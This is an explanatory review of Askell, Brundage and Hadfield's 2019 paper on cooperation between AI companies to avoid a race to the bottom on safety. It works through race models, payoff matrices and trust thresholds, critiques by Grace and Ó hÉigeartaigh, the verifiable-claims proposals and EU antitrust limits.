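# "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019)

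## What the paper asked, and why OpenAI asked it in 2019

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" is a July 2019 policy paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. It addresses the worry that competition could push AI companies to spend less on making their systems safe than they would like. The authors think companies can partly solve this problem themselves by cooperating on safety while still competing in research and products. They name five factors that make such cooperation more likely and suggest four strategies for encouraging it.

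Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all held positions at OpenAI in 2019. Askell, a philosopher, was a research scientist in ethics and policy, and Brundage worked on AI policy. Gillian Hadfield, who has degrees in law and economics, was a senior policy advisor there from 2018 to 2023, according to her website. On 10 July 2019, OpenAI published a shorter companion post, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, credited to Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director.

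Askell had tried out the argument at Harvard that April. The notice for the talk, Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), begins with the question of why, if competition makes AI developers cut corners, this so seldom happens in other private markets. Unsafe products usually lose money. People wouldn't pay much for a car whose brakes didn't work, as OpenAI remarked in the companion post. So the paper had to explain both what competition adds and what is different about AI.

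Askell, Brundage and Hadfield define responsible development as building AI so that its risks of harm are tolerable to most people and the evidence for that is acceptable. A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. For example, when someone near the front of a concert audience stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, with sore legs and much the same view as before, but nobody would gain by being the only one to sit down.

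A race to the bottom on safety works the same way. If a company moves money from testing to development, it can expect to finish higher in the race and its rivals lower, which gives them a reason to cut their own testing to regain their position. The companies end up in roughly the order in which they began, but each has a riskier system. Participants in a recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), behaved somewhat like this. They responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An idealised game is weak evidence about how a company would act, but the results match the pattern the argument relies on.

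### A promise to step aside, and a model held back

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it feared the last stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In his *Testimony* to two congressional subcommittees, co-founder Greg Brockman (2018) described the clause as a step "to avoid an uncoordinated race".

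A leader with a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, and a rival's promise to help weakens that reason. Askell and her co-authors cite the clause as an example of what companies might agree to when the frontrunners are close. It is unclear how much the clause would have reassured a leader, since OpenAI itself would have judged which projects were aligned and safety-conscious. Euronews (2026) reported that the promise no longer appeared in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026.

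In the charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It began to do so on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns from data). GPT-2 could continue a passage in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news or automate spam. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the developers, including Brundage and Clark, called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work.

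On the day of the announcement, Askell, Brundage and Clark recorded a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage pointed out that people had held back models and code before. He said it was new to do so openly because of misuse, in the hope of making this a norm among AI labs. Askell welcomed the field's wider shift from describing problems towards looking for solutions, including cooperation.

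In May OpenAI moved to what it called staged release, in which it would publish a family of models gradually and study the effects between releases. It released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could already train something as capable, and shared larger versions with selected partners. By the time it released the full model, about nine months after the first announcement, larger language models had already appeared, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the original worry misplaced in retrospect, though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release its systems step by step.

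Altman may well be right about GPT-2. Either way, the episode is relevant to the 2019 paper because one developer's caution delays a technology only until others can build it.

### The race model behind the argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) had already modelled how AI developers might race to the bottom. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a team can raise its score by cutting safety. This can help a lot when μ is small, but capability mostly decides the race when μ is large.

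The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

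The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any capability, its own included, so that all choose the same *s*. Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams go on cutting until gain and cost balance, at *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

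*s* = μ/(*en*),

and a probability of disaster of 1 − μ/(*en*). (If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.) More teams or more enmity make the result worse, and a greater role for skill makes it better.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

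| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Surprisingly, the risk is usually higher when teams know each other's capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team without that knowledge cannot adjust its risks in this way. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a large field seldom has a weak winner.

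Later work supports the finding on the number of competitors better than the finding on information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources and finds that dividing it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information has two opposing effects. Rivals may compete less intensely if they learn that they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they learn that they are close. In the paper's model, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge, except when a small lead nearly guarantees winning the race.

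*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) goes further in the other direction. The firms in its model can speed up or pause at any moment and respond to each other, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking a mutual slowdown becomes more tempting. This model seems closer to how AI companies operate, so the 2013 result is a poor reason to reject greater openness, one of the remedies that Askell and her co-authors propose.

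### Why the usual incentives might fail

The race model leaves out the outside incentives for caution that real companies get from customers, courts and regulators. Customers pay more for products they trust. Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes, and regulators can keep an unsafe product off the market or fine its maker. Regulation may also benefit a whole industry. OpenAI gives the example of airlines, which benefit commercially because governments oversee safety and investigate incidents in detail. The paper first argues that these incentives may be too weak for AI, and gives five reasons.

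First, customers know too little about how safe a system is. They could wait and count its failures after release, but they and the public could be harmed in the meantime, and waiting doesn't help if a failure is irreversible. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect irreversible failures to become more likely as systems grow more capable and people rely on them in more areas of life.

The companies may not know enough either. Engineers find it hard to see why a neural network produces a given output, and they cannot test every input, so an overconfident company will spend too little on precautions without meaning to. Regulators who lack the same knowledge may be too strict or too lax. An invented case in OpenAI's post combines the two problems. A company rushes out drone software with a popular feature that "explains" the system's decisions. The company knows that the explanations mislead, but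 gets away with it because the regulators lack the expertise to notice.

AI products can also harm people who neither buy nor sell them, which economists call a negative externality. If a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, for example, the defendants suffer. Some harms are too diffuse to attribute to one company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Some would fall on future generations, who cannot sue. Others may be too large for any company or insurer to cover, and because a company can lose no more than it has, it may give too little weight to disasters of that size.

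Regulation could in principle fix much of this, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubt it will be easy. In 2019, few laws dealt specifically with AI. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and bad rules can hold back innovation or even increase the danger. AI companies can also move to another country, which tempts governments to compete for them with looser rules. And AI systems can act far faster than any agency, as sudden market crashes involving automated trading have shown.

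The last reason is the possibility of very rapid progress. If one company suddenly made many years' worth of ordinary progress, it might gain so large an advantage that customers' opinions hardly mattered to it and courts could not enforce damages against it. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and the authors present it as a hypothesis that some people hold. Better testing and better law could fix the other four weaknesses over time, but a sudden leap would leave no time for that. The authors add that steady progress could also be too fast for the law to keep up.

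Askell, Brundage and Hadfield do not estimate how much AI companies spend on safety or how much they should, and they leave open whether a harmful race will occur.

Their answer to the Harvard question follows from the same reasoning. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure (with some self-regulation) already make drug makers bear much of the cost of unsafe products. Companies can still race, but these pressures limit how far safety can fall. The authors concede in a footnote that there may be other explanations. Perhaps the best strategy in such races is not to seek a strong lead, or perhaps something nobody has identified makes cutting corners unattractive. If so, the same might hold for AI, and there would be less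 reason to worry.

The paper also assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, meaning an extra gain from being first to develop or release a kind of system. It acknowledges that this advantage may not exist. An early company might attract scarce talent and data, or win customers who later find it costly to switch, but a company might also do well by staying just behind the leader. If being first brings little benefit, a company has little reason to skimp on testing to get there. The paper also assumes that money spent on safety adds less to a company's speed than the same money spent elsewhere.

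Finally, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they say that a wish to avoid doing harm can also motivate a company. The practical reason for this assumption, OpenAI writes in the companion post, is that even where a company and its staff want to build safe systems, they are more likely to do so if it doesn't cost them money.

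## The argument: five factors that decide whether companies cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analyse the problem as a game between two AI companies. Each company either cooperates, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or defects, by letting that investment fall in order to gain on its rival.

Companies also have collective action problems that nobody else should want them to solve. In a price war, sellers would earn more if they all kept their prices up, but customers benefit from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing not to undercut each other. By contrast, a race to the bottom on safety harms the public as well as the companies.

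### The game and the five factors

Each company faces four possible outcomes. The letters stand for what it expects to gain from each:

| | The other company cooperates | The other company defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The company cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **The company defects** | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the other will cooperate. The company does better to cooperate if

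*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The left side is the expected payoff from cooperating, and the right side is the expected payoff from defecting. The other company makes the same comparison with its own payoffs and its own estimate. Each of the five factors corresponds to one of the five letters.

High trust means a high *p*. In the companion post, OpenAI suggests that companies can earn trust by revealing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to a high standard and developing safety benchmarks together.

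Shared upside means that *a* is high, so both companies gain a lot if both are careful. OpenAI's example is Risk Salon, which holds events where people who work on fraud, risk and compliance at different companies can talk openly. Attendees seem to come mainly because everyone gains from better ways of managing risk.

Low exposure means that a company loses little by being careful when its rival is not, so *b* is not too bad. For example, manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell electronics in the EU. Those that switched had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because the law kept those competitors' products off the market.

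Low advantage means that *c* is low. A company that makes USB connectors would gain little by departing from the standard, because its connectors would then fit hardly any devices.

Shared downside means that *d*, the payoff when nobody is careful, is low. If one company's accident can damage public trust in the whole industry, every company has a reason to avoid that outcome. After the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the American nuclear industry set up its own safety inspectorate.

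The solder and USB examples are less encouraging than they look. A law punishes companies that defect on solder, and a product that departs from the USB standard doesn't work. A barely tested AI model runs on the same computers as a carefully tested one, so a safety standard for AI won't enforce itself the way a connector standard does.

The usual incentives for caution change the same payoffs. Fines, damages and customers who pay less for unsafe products lower *c* and *d*, while customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. The payoffs also depend on what each company believes, so changing either its incentives or its beliefs can change them. For instance, a government could reward responsible development, or someone could show a company that it has underestimated a risk.

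### How much trust is enough

Askell and colleagues write that each company has a "trust threshold", but they give no formula for it. Rearranging their inequality gives

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

Here *a* − *c* is what a company gains by cooperating if the other cooperates too, and *d* − *b* is what it loses by cooperating if the other defects. If both are positive, the company should cooperate whenever *p* is above

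*p*\* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

Take *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. The threshold is 4/6, so the company should cooperate only if it is more than about two-thirds sure of its rival. Changing one payoff at a time makes it less demanding:

| Change | Factor | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.67 |
| *a* rises from 10 to 12 | Shared upside | 0.50 |
| *b* rises from 0 to 2 | Low exposure | 0.50 |
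| *c* falls from 8 to 5 | Low advantage | 0.44 |
| *d* falls from 4 to 2 | Shared downside | 0.50 |

High trust is missing from the table because it leaves the threshold where it is and helps a company to reach it.

Game theorists call a game with payoffs like these a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the one who stays behind gets nothing. Each company most wants both to take care, but will defect if it expects the other to, so trust between them can solve the problem.

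If *c* rises to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the company gets 12 by defecting against a careful rival and only 10 by cooperating, so it should defect even if it is certain that the rival will cooperate. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other side does, and trust cannot help until somebody changes the payoffs. The philosopher Jon Elster's definition of collective action problems covers only cases like this. Askell and colleagues loosened it to include companies that defect because of what they expect others to do. Their term therefore covers both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, although a company that says "we would be careful if they were" is telling the truth only in the Stag Hunt.

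Trust can even do harm, because a company that becomes more confident in its rival's caution may become less cautious itself. Suppose that *a* = 10, *b* = 3, *c* = 12 and *d* = −20, perhaps because two careless companies would cause a disaster that ruined both. Each company would rather be careful alone than have both be careless, but if it feels sure its rival will be careful, it can get 12 instead of 10 by cutting corners. Being careful is the better choice only while *p* is below 0.92. This is an anti-coordination game, in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their footnotes, but it deserves more attention because it results from a very large shared downside, which they count as a help to cooperation.

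Footnote 43 also contains a mistake. It lists a rise in *c* and a fall in *b* as changes that make the first company more likely to cooperate, but the inequality in footnote 42 and the list of factors in the main text both show that these changes make it less likely to. The mistake may come from mixing up the two companies, since *b* and *c* trade places for the second one. Nothing else in the paper depends on it. The footnote also oversimplifies by treating anti-coordination games as the only ones in which trust backfires. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if *c* were 16 instead of 12, more trust would make defecting even more attractive, though the company would defect in any case.

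### Repeated play, spirals and close rivals

Real companies make such choices repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues think makes cooperation easier. Suppose, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with *c* = 12, a company's rival cooperates until the company defects, then never cooperates again. A company that always cooperates gets 10 in every round. If it defects, it gets 12 once and 4 in each round after that. Cooperating brings more in total as long as the chance of each round leading to another is above one in four. The promise of future cooperation and the threat of retaliation make the game resemble a Stag Hunt.

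Repetition encourages cooperation only if a company expects a later round. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress, the scenario that worries them most, could make AI development more like a game that companies play once, because a company that leapt far enough ahead would no longer need to fear retaliation.

In a repeated game, a company also has to consider how far its rival's conduct depends on its own. If the rival will be equally careful or careless whatever the company does, the company gets nothing in return for its own restraint. Cooperation becomes more attractive the more likely the rival is to match the company's care or carelessness.

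Responses like these can make trust spiral up or down. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it in return, and both move closer to their thresholds. If one cuts its safety work, its rival may do the same, and each then has evidence that its suspicion was justified. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness is useful, since an error or misunderstanding could otherwise start a downward spiral that neither company wanted.

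Cooperation is harder between close rivals. When the gap is small, a little less testing may change who comes first, which raises *c*. In the worked example, raising *c* from 8 to 9 lifts the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.80. Each company also knows that its rival feels the same temptation, so *p* falls as the threshold rises. Disagreement about danger has a similar effect. A company that thinks its systems are safe sees little risk in hurrying. A more cautious company can anticipate this, so it expects its rival not to match its restraint.

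Cooperation is probably harder in a larger field than the two-company game suggests. Suppose a company has four rivals, is 90% sure that each will cooperate, independently of the others, and is left with payoff *b* if even one defects. It can then be only 66% sure that all four will cooperate, just short of the 67% it needs in the worked example.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Cooperation comes in degrees, since a company can spend a little less on testing without abandoning it. A company can also defect without meaning to. In the game, each side knows exactly what the other has done, but real companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, or even what the agreement requires. This last simplification seems the most serious, because companies cannot reward or punish conduct they cannot see.

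### Is AI development this kind of race?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that a company gains by racing if the danger is that AI will destroy everyone. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) compares three games in which each of two players either builds a technology or refrains.

The first is an ordinary arms race. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. In the second, the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. The third has a 50% chance of that disaster, and otherwise follows the rules of the arms race. If refraining counts as cooperating, a player's average payoffs are:

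| Game | Both refrain (*a*) | Refrains alone (*b*) | Builds alone (*c*) | Both build (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −10 | −11 | −11 |
| 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −10 | −1 | −6 |

The arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player should always build. In the suicide race, a player should never build, even if the other player is about to. The third game is a Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of 0.80.

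With Grace's numbers, the formula makes building always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and refraining always better if it is above 90%. Within that range, the greater the danger, the less trust a player needs to refrain. At a 60% chance of disaster, the threshold is only 0.50. Grace made the numbers up as an illustration, and the real boundaries could be very different. If extinction is much worse than losing the race, for example, a far smaller risk would make refraining worthwhile.

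Grace's three games are about whether to build AI at all, but another model in the essay is closer to the 2019 game, which is about how carefully to build it. In this model, the players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, an AI that its builders have failed to align with human values has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts everything into speed. A player's best reply is still to put everything into safety, although this guarantees that they lose. Half the benefit of their safety work passes to the opponent, and a safer opponent is worth more to the player than an even chance of winning unsafely. This result depends on the opponent using the research, which a real competitor might not do. Grace thinks the models are probably not very good, and concludes only that it is "very non-obvious that we are in or near an arms race".

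*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that even if companies are racing, they may not have a good reason to. Grace compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city then has little reason to bring in a horse just because other cities are doing so. Grace thinks the distinction between racing and having a good reason to race matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless.

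Askell and colleagues could accept most of Grace's argument. The payoffs in their game are the ones a company expects, so a company that underestimates the danger will defect even when cooperating is in its real interest. They say that correcting mistaken beliefs can sometimes solve the problem. They also warn that some situations only look like collective action problems, and their claim is conditional, so Grace's argument does not refute it. But being conditional also makes the claim weaker. They do not estimate any of the payoffs, so readers cannot learn from the paper which game AI companies are actually in.

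Grace's objection also applies mainly to disasters that would ruin the builder as well as others. If a biased or unreliable product mostly hurts people outside the company, the company's own payoffs may hardly change, and it can still profit from cutting corners. The objection therefore does little to weaken the 2019 argument about these more ordinary harms.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, raises a different doubt in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes at length. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the supposed race between the United States and China for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. Western companies and investors promote the story, and many benefit from it through looser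 regulation and investment.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, gives examples. In 2024, opponents of a California safety-testing bill warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

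The evidence from China is more mixed than the word "fiction" suggests. According to Transformer, the government's main AI plan focuses on spreading applications through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. But its five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public.

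Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the two countries, that does not undermine the 2019 paper, which is about companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that there is a race to AGI "between predominantly US-headquartered companies", which is close to the situation Askell and colleagues had in mind. These competitors share a legal system and could make agreements more easily than two rival powers could.

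Talk of a race can still affect how companies and countries behave. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the story becomes widely believed, and Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The trust threshold shows how this could happen. In a Stag Hunt, two players who would both prefer to be careful will defect once each is sufficiently convinced that the other is racing, even if neither was racing before.

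## The four proposed strategies and how researchers developed them, 2019 to 2022

Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies for changing the five factors that affect whether AI companies cooperate: promote accurate beliefs about the chances of cooperation, collaborate on shared research, open AI development to more oversight, and reward high safety standards. They keep the proposals general because they think detailed long-term policy would be premature. They call all four strategies "robustly desirable", meaning that each should help a lot with at least one factor and is unlikely to do much harm to the others.

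The paper drew little attention at first. An online forum post linking to it received one comment, from a reader who wondered why prizes for getting organisations to coordinate weren't more common. Over the next two years, researchers and lawyers worked through several of the paper's ideas in detail, and some proved harder to carry out than they had seemed.

### Accurate beliefs and shared research

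Askell and colleagues want to correct the belief that safety risks can safely be ignored, as well as exaggerated beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict. They also warn against an unwarranted focus on relative gains. Such a focus can remove the reason to cooperate even when the payoffs stay the same. In the Stag Hunt of the worked example, each company gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that each company cares only about its lead over the other. That lead is 0 when both behave alike, 8 for a company that alone is careless and −8 for one that alone is careful. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, and the two no longer gain anything by both being careful instead of both being careless.

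Companies also need to know that others share their concerns. Public statements can help, and the paper cites the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. The authors admit that such commitments are still abstract. They also advise against needlessly hostile talk about rivals, since it could become self-fulfilling.

This strategy may discourage cooperation, because a company that learns a rival really is cutting corners has less reason to be careful. Better information helps only when companies are more pessimistic than the facts justify, and the paper does not establish how common that is.

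The second strategy is joint research. Companies could work together on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), build datasets for safety research, agree on benchmarks or develop defences against faked audio and video. If they find a cheaper way to make systems safe, a careful company loses less to a careless rival (low exposure), and the careless one gains less by skipping the work (low advantage). Researchers who work together also learn what other companies are doing, which can raise trust.

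In 2019 there was little active collaboration of this kind between institutions, and even less across borders. Askell and colleagues noted that companies find it hard to separate research from product plans, and that security concerns can prevent them from studying a system together. The three researchers hoped experiments such as the staged release of GPT-2 would make sharing less risky.

But a company can contribute to a joint project and still rush its own product out. Shared research makes caution easier but doesn't ensure that companies will use it. Grace's model of safety and speed also relied on the assumption that they would. Companies will probably be most willing to share the work that reveals least about their best systems, which may not be the work most needed for safety.

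### From openness to verifiable claims

The third strategy is meant to give companies better grounds for trusting each other. A company could publish how it makes decisions, explain why it released or withheld a system, admit visitors to its laboratory, or pay outsiders who find flaws. Askell and colleagues expect this to reduce the fear of being the only careful company and the temptation to cheat. They point out that some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to accept strict rules on autonomous weapons.

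Askell, Brundage and Hadfield prefer companies to open up step by step and don't recommend complete openness, which could expose private data or help people misuse a system. If two rivals each disclose a little and then wait for the other to respond, neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step.

However, a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out whatever looks bad. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. The report has 59 authors, including Askell and Hadfield, and builds on a workshop held in April 2019. By then many technology companies had adopted ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. As the report observes, people trust the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not an aircraft manufacturer's publicity about safety.

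Brundage and colleagues want developers to make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. "An outside team attacked this system for a month, and we fixed every serious flaw it found" is a verifiable claim, while "We take safety seriously" hardly qualifies. One question they hope to answer is whether a developer can check that its competitors follow good practice and do not cut corners. In the 2019 paper's game, such a check would give a company evidence for its estimate of *p*, the probability that its rival will cooperate.

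Their ten recommendations concern institutions, software and hardware:

- The institutional proposals are outside audits, "red teaming" (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses), rewards for people who report bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents.
- For software, they recommend audit trails that record how developers built and ran a system, research into how models reach their outputs, and tools that protect the privacy of data used in training.
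- For hardware, they recommend secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses, and public money for academics' computing, so that people outside the industry can test its claims.

Much of this work was still at an early stage. For instance, the auditing recommendation was to set up a task force to study how to organise and pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues also concede that developers cannot make every important claim verifiable, and that governments and standards bodies still have to give companies a reason to behave well. Evidence can also show a company that its rival is careless rather than careful.

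### Rewards, sanctions and when to regulate

The fourth strategy is to change the incentives directly. The public can praise or criticise companies; customers and philanthropists can favour those that are careful; and governments can punish those that are not. Askell and colleagues also suggest early access to the newest computing hardware as a reward specific to AI. A company might welcome such incentives as a way of committing itself to being careful. If the incentives work, they should help with all five factors.

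Someone must then judge who has met the standard and be able to act on that judgement, as the paper's two precedents from other industries show. Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practice. Observers generally consider INPO more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

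This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two industries cannot prove it. Most American electricity companies had regional monopolies when INPO began, so they had less reason than AI companies to race each other. If sanctions do explain the difference, INPO's self-regulation relied on government backing, and companies can do less by themselves than the paper's emphasis on cooperation suggests.

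In a review of the wider literature, *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) distinguish three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and community self-organising. The 2019 strategies rely mostly on self-organising, though the fourth draws on all three. INPO combines self-organising with regulation. The review also separates situations where acting for the common good serves each party's own interest from those where it doesn't. This is roughly the difference between the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it affects which solution is likely to be enough.

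*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which regulation can also do harm. Teams race through a fixed number of development rounds, earning a little in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Careful teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Careless teams skip the precautions and move at a higher speed *v*, but they run a risk *r* of a setback that wipes out all their gains. They also earn nothing from any round in which they are caught. A third type of team starts out careful and then copies its rival's previous move. Teams tend to imitate the more successful ones, and the model shows which behaviour spreads.

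In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Call the average payoff per round to each of two careful teams, which share the prize, one unit. Two careless teams also share it but finish *v* times as fast, so each can expect *v*(1 − *r*) units. They therefore do better than two careful teams if *r* is below

1 − 1/*v*.

A careless team that meets a careful one wins the whole prize, worth 2*v*(1 − *r*) on average, and the careful team gets nothing. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. Adding its payoffs from the two encounters gives 1 for a careful team and 3*v*(1 − *r*) for a careless one. Careful behaviour therefore spreads only if *r* is above

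1 − 1/(3*v*).

If careless teams are one and a half times as fast, these boundaries are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of a setback | How teams come to behave | What would pay them best as a group | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessly | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Carelessly | Care | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Carefully | Care | Little or none |

Regulation helps over a wider range when there are more teams, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless team that beats the rest.

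In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, so careful teams usually do well and the chance of getting caught strongly affects behaviour. If the risk of a setback is low, teams may be more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues would then encourage risk-taking. In a short race, getting caught makes little difference, even if a careless team loses its earnings from every later round, because it can still win the prize. Teams that copy their rivals don't change this result. The model supports the concern in the 2019 paper that retaliation will not restrain companies if progress is very rapid. It also suggests that a regulator in such a race would have to threaten teams with losing the prize itself.

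The case against regulation is weaker than it looks in the table. "Welfare" in this model is the average payoff to the teams, and when Han and colleagues let the damage from a setback spread, it falls on other teams in the race. But Askell and her co-authors were largely concerned with harm to people who neither build nor buy AI. A regulator who counted that harm would have reason to step in at a risk below 33%.

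### What competition law allows

Antitrust law may forbid companies from cooperating. Askell and colleagues wrote that joint research must be good for competition and comply with antitrust law, but they did not work out which of their proposals would comply. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua, an antitrust lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, took up that question under European Union law. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation and found that several could be illegal.

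The main obstacle is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An informal understanding can count as an agreement, and companies can break the law by reaching one even if they never act on it. The rule applies to American companies whose conduct affects trade in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield think cooperation that raises concerns in Europe would probably raise similar ones in the United States.

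The companies can get an exemption if they prove that their agreement brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, which Hua and Belfield call the "assist clause", illustrates the difficulty. Article 101 doesn't cover a promise that one company makes entirely by itself, but if its rivals announced similar promises, regulators might infer an understanding between them. In a case about container shipping, the Commission took the preliminary view that carriers could break the law by publicly announcing future price rises, even without a direct agreement.

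Carrying out the promise could be a separate breach of competition law, particularly if the helper and the leader were close competitors and few others remained. The companies could argue that their cooperation made AI safer. But they would need evidence that racing makes it less safe, and competition lawyers generally expect rivalry to improve products. The arrangement would be easier to defend if more strong competitors stayed outside it, but it would then do less to slow the race.

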